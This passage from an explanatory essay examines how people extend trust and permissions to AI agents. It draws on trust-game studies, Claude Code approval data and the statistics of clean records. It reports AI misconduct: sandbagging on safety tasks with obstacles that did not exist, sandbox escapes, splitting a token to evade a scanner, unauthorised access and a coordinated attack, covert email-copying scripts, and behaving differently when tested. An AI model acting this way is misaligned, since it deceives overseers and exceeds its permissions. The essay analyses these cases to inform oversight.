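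The expected return also depended on who the sender was. When the researchers described the sender as a doctor, an AI or a famous person instead of using the neutral description, the average expected return ranged from 29.8% to 44.7%. A sender who passed on $6 would get back between $5.36, a loss, and $8.05, a profit. Describing the sender as warm raised the expected return much more than describing them as competent.

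These results show how much GPT-4.1 expects people to repay, and to whom. They give little evidence of whether it would treat someone better for having trusted it. Yan and colleagues assume that the share returned stays the same however much the sender risks, so their method can't detect a receiver who returns a larger share when the sender risks more.

### Promises in repeated games

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five AI agents play ten rounds of six games. In each round, every agent privately planned its move, announced a move to the others, and then chose what to do. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated its trust in each of the others from 1 to 5. It reread its ratings before the next round.

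| Model | Fewest broken announcements | Most broken announcements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (joint project) | 96.7% (shared bill) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (joint project) | 61.9% (finding a volunteer) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (shared fishing lake) | 98.6% (crowded bar) |

These figures come from groups in which all five agents used the same model. None of the three models was honest or dishonest in general. In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, they had already planned more than 90% of the breaches privately.

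The shared bill shows why a count of broken announcements can mislead. Five diners split the cost equally. An expensive dish costs $8 and is worth $10 to the person who eats it, while a cheap one costs $2 and is worth $5. If all five order the cheap dish, each comes out $3 ahead, compared with $2 if all five order the expensive one. But any one diner gains $3.80 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost. GPT-5.2's agents ordered the expensive dish. Llama's agents broke their announcements about as often, but by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, which left everyone better off.

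Claude's agents became more honest but not more cooperative. They all broke their announcements in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and their average trust in one another eventually rose from 1.00 to 2.92. They still earned only about $2 a round because they kept ordering the expensive dish, just more openly. In a different game, where players put money into a shared pool, honesty did come with more cooperation. Claude's agents broke fewer announcements, rated one another as more trustworthy, and raised their earnings from 5.00 to 6.07 tokens, out of a possible 7.50.

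Some agents relied on announcements that others didn't follow. When one Llama agent shared a bill with four Claude agents, it tended to order cheaply if they announced that they would, but they ordered the expensive dish anyway. The Llama agent earned an average of $0.02 a round, while the Claude agents earned $2.62 each. A person might have seen the Llama agent's cooperation as a reason to repay it, but the Claude agents kept taking advantage of it over ten rounds.

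Shi and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own outcome, so an agent that broke its word for money was arguably following instructions. They warn against treating their rates as estimates of how often AI systems deceive people in ordinary use. They also note that an agent's private plan is itself text generated by the model and may not reveal what produced the agent's decision.

### A saboteur in the negotiations

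Judging others correctly is a separate skill from acting on that judgement. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate 20 projects in turn, with issues such as where to put a site and how much compensation to pay. Four agents wanted a deal and one secretly wanted the talks to fail. A deal needed four votes, so the honest agents could pass one without the saboteur. Every project had at least one deal that met their minimum demands.

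After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted one another. They carried only these scores into the next negotiation. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and the scoring method.

The table shows how often agents reached a deal when they chose their own criteria for scoring trust. In the main setting, two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, which held out for more than their minimum. In the other setting, only one honest agent was a hard bargainer.

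| What agents had | Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trust scores | 47.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Their own scores | 47.0% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% |
| Their own scores and guidance on using them | 47.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |
| The same guidance, but every score set to 0.5 | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 49.0% |
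| The same guidance, but random scores | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |

The scores alone produced no statistically reliable gain. With guidance on how to use them, Grok improved by 9 to 23 points over having no scores, depending on which of the three scoring methods was used. Gemini, whose free-form scores identified the saboteur more reliably, gained less. The last two rows suggest that the guidance works only when the scores are informative.

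Many failed negotiations came close to a deal. An honest hard bargainer would turn down an acceptable offer to hold out for a better one, and the saboteur would vote against it too. The hard bargainer usually distrusted the saboteur but almost never noticed that the saboteur's "no" vote made its own vote decisive. A person might make the same mistake, but people who know that a colleague always votes no usually learn to count votes without him.

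### What would show a stable disposition

An employer who trusts a bookkeeper expects her to be honest even in situations the employer hasn't seen. Generous play in a game is weak evidence of such a disposition, even in people, as the last rounds of the trust games showed. But an employer usually has other evidence about a person, and a bookkeeper's character doesn't change when she gets new instructions.

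The same behaviour can arise in more ways in a language model. Researchers have published trust-game results for three decades, and a model trained on that literature could repeat the human average as a fact about economics. Yan and colleagues even told the models to imagine being behavioural economists. The wording of a prompt can also produce the behaviour directly, as it may have when Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their outcomes. An agent that always did what it announced in one game but usually didn't in another has no single level of honesty for a user to rely on.

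In the repeated games and the negotiations, the agents' trust scores were private, so each agent could only guess from its partners' actions how much they trusted it. These studies can show whether agents adjust to their partners' actions, but not whether they respond to being trusted.

A stronger test would use ordinary work instead of a game the model may recognise. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a firm and could save time by checking orders less carefully. Researchers would tell some copies that the owner will review every order, and others that she is relying on them and won't look. They would repeat the comparison with different tasks, wordings and instructions, including some that reward haste. If a model took at least as much care when the owner relied on it, and its behaviour on some tasks predicted its behaviour on others, that would be much better evidence of a disposition than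 a generous repayment in one game.

Researchers could use the same tasks to test what a model learns from approval. They could train one copy on users' immediate ratings and another on checked results, then give each copy to new users without telling them which one they had. If the first copy won more trust and made more mistakes, it would have learned from approval to please people at their expense. If the two copies were about equally accurate, users' ratings would contain more information about what users need than the critics believe.

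## How users give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience

The firm's owner can treat an AI agent much as she treated her new bookkeeper. She can give it narrow permissions at first, widen them after good work and narrow them after mistakes. People who design agents call this earned autonomy.

The main advantage of giving an agent freedom gradually is that early mistakes do little damage. The owner also learns how the agent handles her own files and suppliers, which she can't learn from a developer's tests. Once the agent has done a job well many times, checking its work may take more effort than it saves, as it eventually did with the payments program.

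*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes basing an agent's permissions on the stakes as well as its reputation. Agents with a good enough reputation would get standing permission for routine tasks whose effects people can easily reverse. In fields such as healthcare, permissions would vary with the risk, and the system would withdraw them automatically when an agent no longer qualified. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) says designers can set autonomy separately from capability, and lists five roles a user can take: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user could therefore remain the approver of a very capable agent if its mistakes would be serious.

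Critics question how far the comparison with an employee holds. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents don't respond to career incentives or penalties as people do, and argues that their authority should depend on current evidence. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) accepts giving agents more freedom gradually within a fixed limit, but objects to raising that limit because of good performance. It also asks whether a permission should still count after the agent's model or memory has changed, even if the earlier version had a clean record.

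### From reading to running commands

Suppose the owner's agent takes 100 actions on a typical day. It reads files 60 times, edits them 25 times and runs 15 commands. Ten of the edits are in a drafts folder, and ten of the commands are routine ones that produce reports. The owner changes one yes-or-no rule at a time.

| When | Change to the rules | Actions a day the agent can take without asking |
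| --- | --- | --- |
| First week | It may read files | 60 |
| After a month | It may edit the drafts folder | 70 |
| After three months | It may edit the other folders | 85 |
| After six months | It may run the routine commands | 95 |
| After it overwrites a ledger | It may no longer edit the other folders | 80 |

The owner gives the agent more freedom in steps, then reduces it by one step after the agent spoils a ledger. She doesn't have to conclude that the agent is broken, and can still let it run reports.

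Software developers also grant some permissions more readily than others. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. More than half (56.1%) said they would never give an agent full administrative control of the machine. Most (82.2%) were more willing to grant a permission if the agent was working in a controlled environment.

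Such rules can't express everything an owner cares about. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that people had written in their instructions to Claude Code. By a strict standard, only 4.4% had a matching built-in control. A permission can block access to a folder, but it can't check the content an agent writes there, so a rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on the agent following it. An agent can also do unwanted work without breaking any rule. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had changed others as well.

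There is some evidence that people narrow permissions when an agent makes mistakes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant to share their data. When the assistant asked only for data it needed, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share". When it also asked for data it didn't need, 25.6% never did. This difference may be partly because people had fewer chances to choose "always share", but only five of the 20 questions included unneeded data. Participants' caution also depended on noticing the mistake, and they shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary.

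### Why approvals and interruptions can rise together

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the largest set of records on how users give agents more freedom with experience. It covers people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approval, in which the agent acts without asking permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

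More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

These trends are compatible because an interruption need not mean distrust. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to stop the agent midway, while someone who lets it run has to interrupt it to prevent a mistake. The bookkeeper's colleague made the same change when she stopped checking every invoice and began stepping in when something looked wrong.

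A rough calculation shows how much this explanation would have to account for. Suppose people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when they don't, however experienced they are. If auto-approval rises from 20% to 40% of turns, and interruptions from 5% to 9%, the two rates must be 1% and 21%:

- New users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- Experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

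That is a very large gap, and Anthropic's post doesn't give separate rates to check it against. Perhaps experienced users also interrupt more within each mode. Anthropic suggests they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

People also interrupted for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% were to supply missing context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Some of them may be watching closely and finding nothing wrong, but the interruption rate alone doesn't distinguish them from people who aren't watching.

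### Whether the rise is a rise in trust

Anthropic says the gradual increase in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". But the records measure reliance, which could have increased for other reasons.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so new users began with manual approval whatever they thought of the agent. Some may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting. Anthropic acknowledges that the default may explain part of the change.

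The experienced users were also an unusual group. Anyone who joined after 19 September and completed 750 sessions by the day of the post had averaged about five sessions a day. Most people who disliked the agent would probably have left long before their 750th session. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If 12 of the first group and 18 of the second remain after 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve has risen from 20% to 40% without anyone coming to trust the agent more. Anthropic could test this by following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

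Better models are another possible explanation, but one of Anthropic's other measures suggests they are not the whole explanation. The longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth, with no jump at each new model, so it may partly reflect users getting used to the agent.

Interviews show that users give agents more freedom partly because they come to trust them. Two of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention once an agent had worked reliably several times, and 31.8% of the survey respondents reported doing so. But 33.6% of those asked said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, which can happen without any increase in trust. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then found that the requests were all alike and "stopped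 caring". Another skipped reading altogether when a job was due in three hours. In a log of approvals, these people would look the same as someone who had checked the agent's work for months and found it good.

None of this measures whether the agent was reliable enough to justify the freedom users gave it. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people relying more on an agent because it had improved. However, Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded, and the averages can't show whether the employees who stepped in less were the ones getting better work.

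In spring 2026, Anthropic let three external groups run their own studies on summaries of its usage data. They asked about collaboration, people's feelings and productivity, but a similar study could eventually let outside researchers look more closely at the permissions users give agents.

### The planted command

To find out whether people check what they approve, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic ran. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a separate classifier that checks the agent's actions and blocks those it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

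An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| What happened to the planted command | Number of testers |
| --- | --- |
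| Tester and automatic check both stopped it | 137 |
| Only the automatic check stopped it | 800 |
| Only the tester stopped it | 6 |
| Neither stopped it | 110 |

Adding the human to the automatic check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop could come from differences between people, since those who click fastest may also reach their fiftieth prompt most often.

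The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than they would be at work. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many of the planted commands, they would still approve most of them.

Anthropic's records of ordinary use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which would be reasonable if 97% of the commands were safe. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read some requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.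 Users chose their own modes, so differences between the users and their tasks may explain part of the gap.

The company sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in these results. In the same post, it promotes auto mode as a way to leave Claude running for hours and says that business customers who use the mode produce about 25% more code changes.

An earlier independent test found that the automatic check performed much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the job were not. The April version of the check failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This was partly because more than a third of all actions fell outside what the check examined. Among the actions it did examine, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and wrongly blocked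 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's earlier figure of 17% missed in real use, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Even so, a system that recognises blatantly dangerous commands may still be poor at detecting when an agent exceeds its task, for example by tidying a second folder when it was asked to tidy only one.

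The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't keep people safe, but he notes that the automatic check still missed 11% of the planted commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful.

### Habit or informed trust

People do better when the requests are few and easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved actions one by one, some left the decisions to an automatic reviewer, and others set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

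Based on Yan's published counts, people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% for the automatic reviewer and 40% for people with standing rules. The 60% is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, but Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions and stopped after 18. The unwanted actions also differed, because they went beyond the task but weren't necessarily dangerous.

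Standing rules did worst mainly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which made them look cautious, but then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead.

Real approval prompts often give people less information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says most of them show a raw command on a single line. Even a clear description may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. For example, copying the supplier list is usually harmless, but not if the next step is to post it on a public website.

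People who tire of approval prompts may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31 the user had approved a prompt that didn't make the action's effect clear. Nobody knows how many sessions of each kind ended without damage, so the counts can't show which practice is riskier.

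Asking more often can make an agent less safe if the reviewer's attention runs out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion from a model of a tiring reviewer, and Anthropic's figures can illustrate it. Suppose an agent asks a reviewer about 100 actions, four of them dangerous and evenly spread. If she catches 17% of the dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second, she will catch an average of 0.44 dangerous actions. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, and these include three of the four dangerous ones, she will catch an average of 3 × 0.17 = 0.51, even though one dangerous action goes ahead without review.

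Asking for approval at every step seems to build habit more than informed trust, at least when prompts are frequent and hard to read. Prompts also come too early for users to learn much from them, before anyone knows how the action will turn out. Users get better evidence from the finished work, and 73.9% of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they review an agent's changes by hand. Manual review works fairly well for code, which people can run and test. Anthropic warns that the shift from approving to monitoring may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

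New users of Claude Code no longer begin by approving actions manually. Anthropic made auto mode, in which the agent acts mostly without asking, the default for its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Cursor offers a similar automatic review. The freedom Claude Code starts with is based on Anthropic's tests rather than the user's experience with the agent. Users who want to grant that freedom gradually have to restrict the agent's permissions themselves on the first day.

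## What a record of good behaviour shows about an AI system

When the firm's owner lets her agent edit another folder after a good month, she expects it to keep behaving as it has so far. She expected the same of her bookkeeper. But a clean record proves less than most people assume, for people and machines alike.

### What 750 clean runs rule out

Suppose the agent has done 750 jobs without a failure. If it fails at a rate p, and each job is independent of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^750. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about one in 2,000, so the owner can safely rule 1% out. At 0.4% the chance is about 5%, and statisticians commonly draw the line there. They call 0.4% the 95% upper bound, because a higher rate would produce a record this clean less than one time in 20. After n clean runs,

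upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate the record allows | Failures in a million runs at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 750 | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the owner can't tell that from 750 jobs. A developer whose agent does a million jobs has to plan for the possibility of 4,000 failures.

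The same arithmetic counts against an all-or-nothing standard. One failure in 750 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.40% to 0.63%. Unless the failure reveals a fault that will recur, it justifies only slightly less trust.

An employer can often put a bookkeeper's error rate below 3 ÷ n after n clean jobs, mostly because she knows what other bookkeepers are like. Suppose half of bookkeepers are careful and make a serious mistake in one job in 10,000, while the other half are careless and make one in 100. After 300 clean jobs, the record alone is consistent with a rate of 1%. But a careless bookkeeper would get through 300 jobs without a serious mistake only about 5% of the time, so the employer can be about 95% sure that hers is careful and should expect a serious mistake in roughly 0.06% of future jobs.

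Nobody has comparable knowledge of a new AI model. There might be a third kind of agent that does 10,000 jobs well and then wipes a folder the first time the disk is full, and 300 successful jobs would be little evidence against that.

The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure, that the agent and its work stay the same, and that the runs are independent. With AI systems, each of these assumptions can easily be wrong.

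### Failures that nobody noticed

If the owner would notice only a quarter of the agent's failures, the upper bound on its failure rate after 750 apparently clean jobs is 12 ÷ 750, or 1.6%, four times the original bound.

Even a developer with dedicated monitoring can take weeks to find a failure. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found out on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity. For almost eight weeks, the agent's record would have looked clean. OpenAI also found that its staff had sometimes misread alerts. If an agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, they assumed it hadn't got out of its restricted environment, even though it had contacted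 outside services.

Poor work is even harder to detect. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI investigation of its GPT-6 Astra model. Researchers noticed that when the model worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks. It met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when they described the tasks as safety research, and about 16% when they described them as research on making models more capable.

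In most of the sessions where the researchers first saw the model underperform on safety work, OpenAI's monitors had not flagged misconduct, and the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. Marcus Williams, who helped report the finding, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model may find such tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. A supervisor who saw only the safety work would probably have concluded that the tasks were hard.

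### When the model or the job changes

An update that makes an AI system more accurate can still leave its users worse off. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues describe this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People who work with a system for a while learn where it tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge out of date.

Suppose a program codes 100 invoices a week and gets 80 right. All 20 mistakes are on foreign invoices, so the owner checks those and no errors get through. The developer then releases a version that gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are on domestic invoices. The owner still checks only the foreign ones, so all ten errors get through. The program's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%, but the accuracy of the finished accounts has fallen from 100% to 90%.

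Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, that is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. On three high-stakes classification tasks, they found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates. Penalising new errors during training improved compatibility but sometimes reduced accuracy.

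Their systems only made predictions. With agents, an update can also change how a system behaves while it works. This apparently happened with Astra, since OpenAI did not see the same underperformance in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's account of a later model, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes a closer parallel to the invoices. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. A user who had learned to rely on the old version's reports could not have known this from the overall results.

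Fixing one fault in an AI system can introduce another. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI thinks the behaviour may come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but it isn't certain.

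People change too. A bookkeeper may fall into debt or lose interest in the job. But she doesn't usually change overnight, and her employer would notice if someone else turned up to work in her place.

### Many copies with one fault

A developer can collect 3,000 clean runs in a month by having 100 copies of an agent each do one job a day for 30 days. By the formula, the failure rate should then be no higher than 0.1%. But suppose all the copies share a fault triggered by something that happens on one day in 100, such as a bank outage. Every copy fails on those days, so the true failure rate is 1%. The 3,000 runs then amount to only 30 independent observations, one per day, and there is a 74% chance (0.99^30) that all 30 days pass without a failure.

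A hundred bookkeepers who each fail on one day in 100, for separate reasons, have the same average failure rate as the copies. About one of them fails on a typical day, so the fault is soon noticed and the others can cover for her. The copies work without a fault for weeks and then all fail on the same day, so none of them can cover for the others.

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents shared the same training and had influenced one another through messages on an unsanctioned board, so it would be a mistake to treat their conduct as hundreds of separate decisions.

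### When a model recognises a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published an experiment that looked at whether AI models behave more carefully when they are being observed, as an employee might during an audit. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to apply written rules against covert action, such as secretly withholding information from a user, and then put the models in situations unlike those used in training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

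But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn (2025), reports that covert behaviour increased when researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning and decreased when they added them. At least part of the improvement therefore depended on the models recognising the test, and the low rates of covert behaviour may not hold in situations that don't look like tests. Hobbhahn says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where he first saw the problem, mentioned being tested in only 1% or 2% of cases, while later experimental models did so in 20.6%.

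Suppose a model recognises 60% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of 750 clean tests are evidence of how it ordinarily behaves, and the bound rises from 0.4% to 1%.

More recent evidence shows that models can also behave worse in tests than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in comparable real work. All six did better in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

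The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain this result. The test was meant to show whether they respected warnings. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they worked this out, compared with 22.8% when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Presumably, a model that made that guess mistook the warning for a malicious instruction. When Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation by experiment, telling the agents only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or the wrong purpose moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models from one company are a small sample.

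A test record can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Records of real use are less affected. In the same study, models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. These figures leave out any cases in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

### What an employer can't do with a person

An AI system's record also has advantages over a person's. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes three million clean runs. A bookkeeper who did 50 jobs a day would need 240 years, while ten thousand copies of an agent working at the same rate could do it in six days. If the copies worked for many different firms, in different countries and at different times of year, they would also meet more unusual conditions than the bookkeeper would in a career. But a six-day record would miss a fault that appears only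 at the end of the tax year.

Developers can also test a new version on the old version's work before anyone relies on it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers take real conversations from a recent model, remove identifying details, and have the new model continue them from the same starting point. This can reveal faults that the update introduced and ordinary tests weren't designed to find. The method only partly solves the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model can still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and that a simulation that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

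Finally, researchers can look inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on the internal states of six open models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. At the best layer, the probes scored above 0.7 for every model. This means that, given one prompt of each kind, a probe could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result shows that the models register a difference, but the probes are too inaccurate to settle whether a particular clean run was honest.

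Reading a model's written reasoning is easier, but it may be getting less useful. OpenAI found that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better able than GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring of its reasoning.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they can get access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models if an assessment needs them. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers' safeguards, and whether any have tried to during internal use. It will also assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. This is more detail than an employer could get from a bookkeeper's references. However, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the groups will have less access than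 employees do, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access.

### A model that OpenAI suspended and brought back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew its trust in a model and later restored part of it. The model could work on one problem for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring.

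In one task, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the firm's internal messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After searching for an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted on GitHub. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. It said openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

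Earlier models had a better record of staying inside sandboxes because they gave up when they met an obstacle. A more persistent model in the same environment had the time and skill to get out, so the earlier models' good behaviour did not predict what it would do.

OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long jobs. It also built a monitor that follows each job from start to finish and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One missed case was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out first. OpenAI then restored limited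 access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

OpenAI gave no figures for the replay, and it notes that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same misconduct twice. The weeks without incident after the model's return are also only good evidence if the monitor caught whatever went wrong. Still, restoring the model's access was reasonable, because OpenAI relied mainly on having retrained it and made its failures easier to stop, rather than on its record. By contrast, people who lose an employer's confidence usually have to win it back by behaving well for a long time, and the drivers whose simulated car had swerved came to trust it again after watching it drive normally.

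OpenAI has not always restored access. After the Hugging Face attack, it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. In September, an agent in a training run reached the internet through a gap in the network controls. In its safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, OpenAI had assumed that this couldn't happen and that the monitors would catch any attempt that succeeded. A monitor detected the breach after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI paused work with its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

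Training of other models restarted on 1 October with no live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards. METR and the safety group Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes as of late October.

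### Which record would support which permission

The owner can work out how long a clean record she needs from what a failure would cost her. As before, suppose that leaving a job unchecked saves her two minutes when it goes well. She comes out ahead as long as the failure rate stays below

2 ÷ (2 + minutes lost in a failure)

A cautious owner would wait until the upper bound falls to that level.

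| Permission | Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File invoices unchecked | 10 minutes | 16.7% | 18 |
| Pay suppliers unchecked | 1 hour | 3.2% | 93 |
| Delete old files that have a backup | 1 hour | 3.2% | 93 |
| Delete old files that have no backup | 160 hours | 0.02% | 14,400 |

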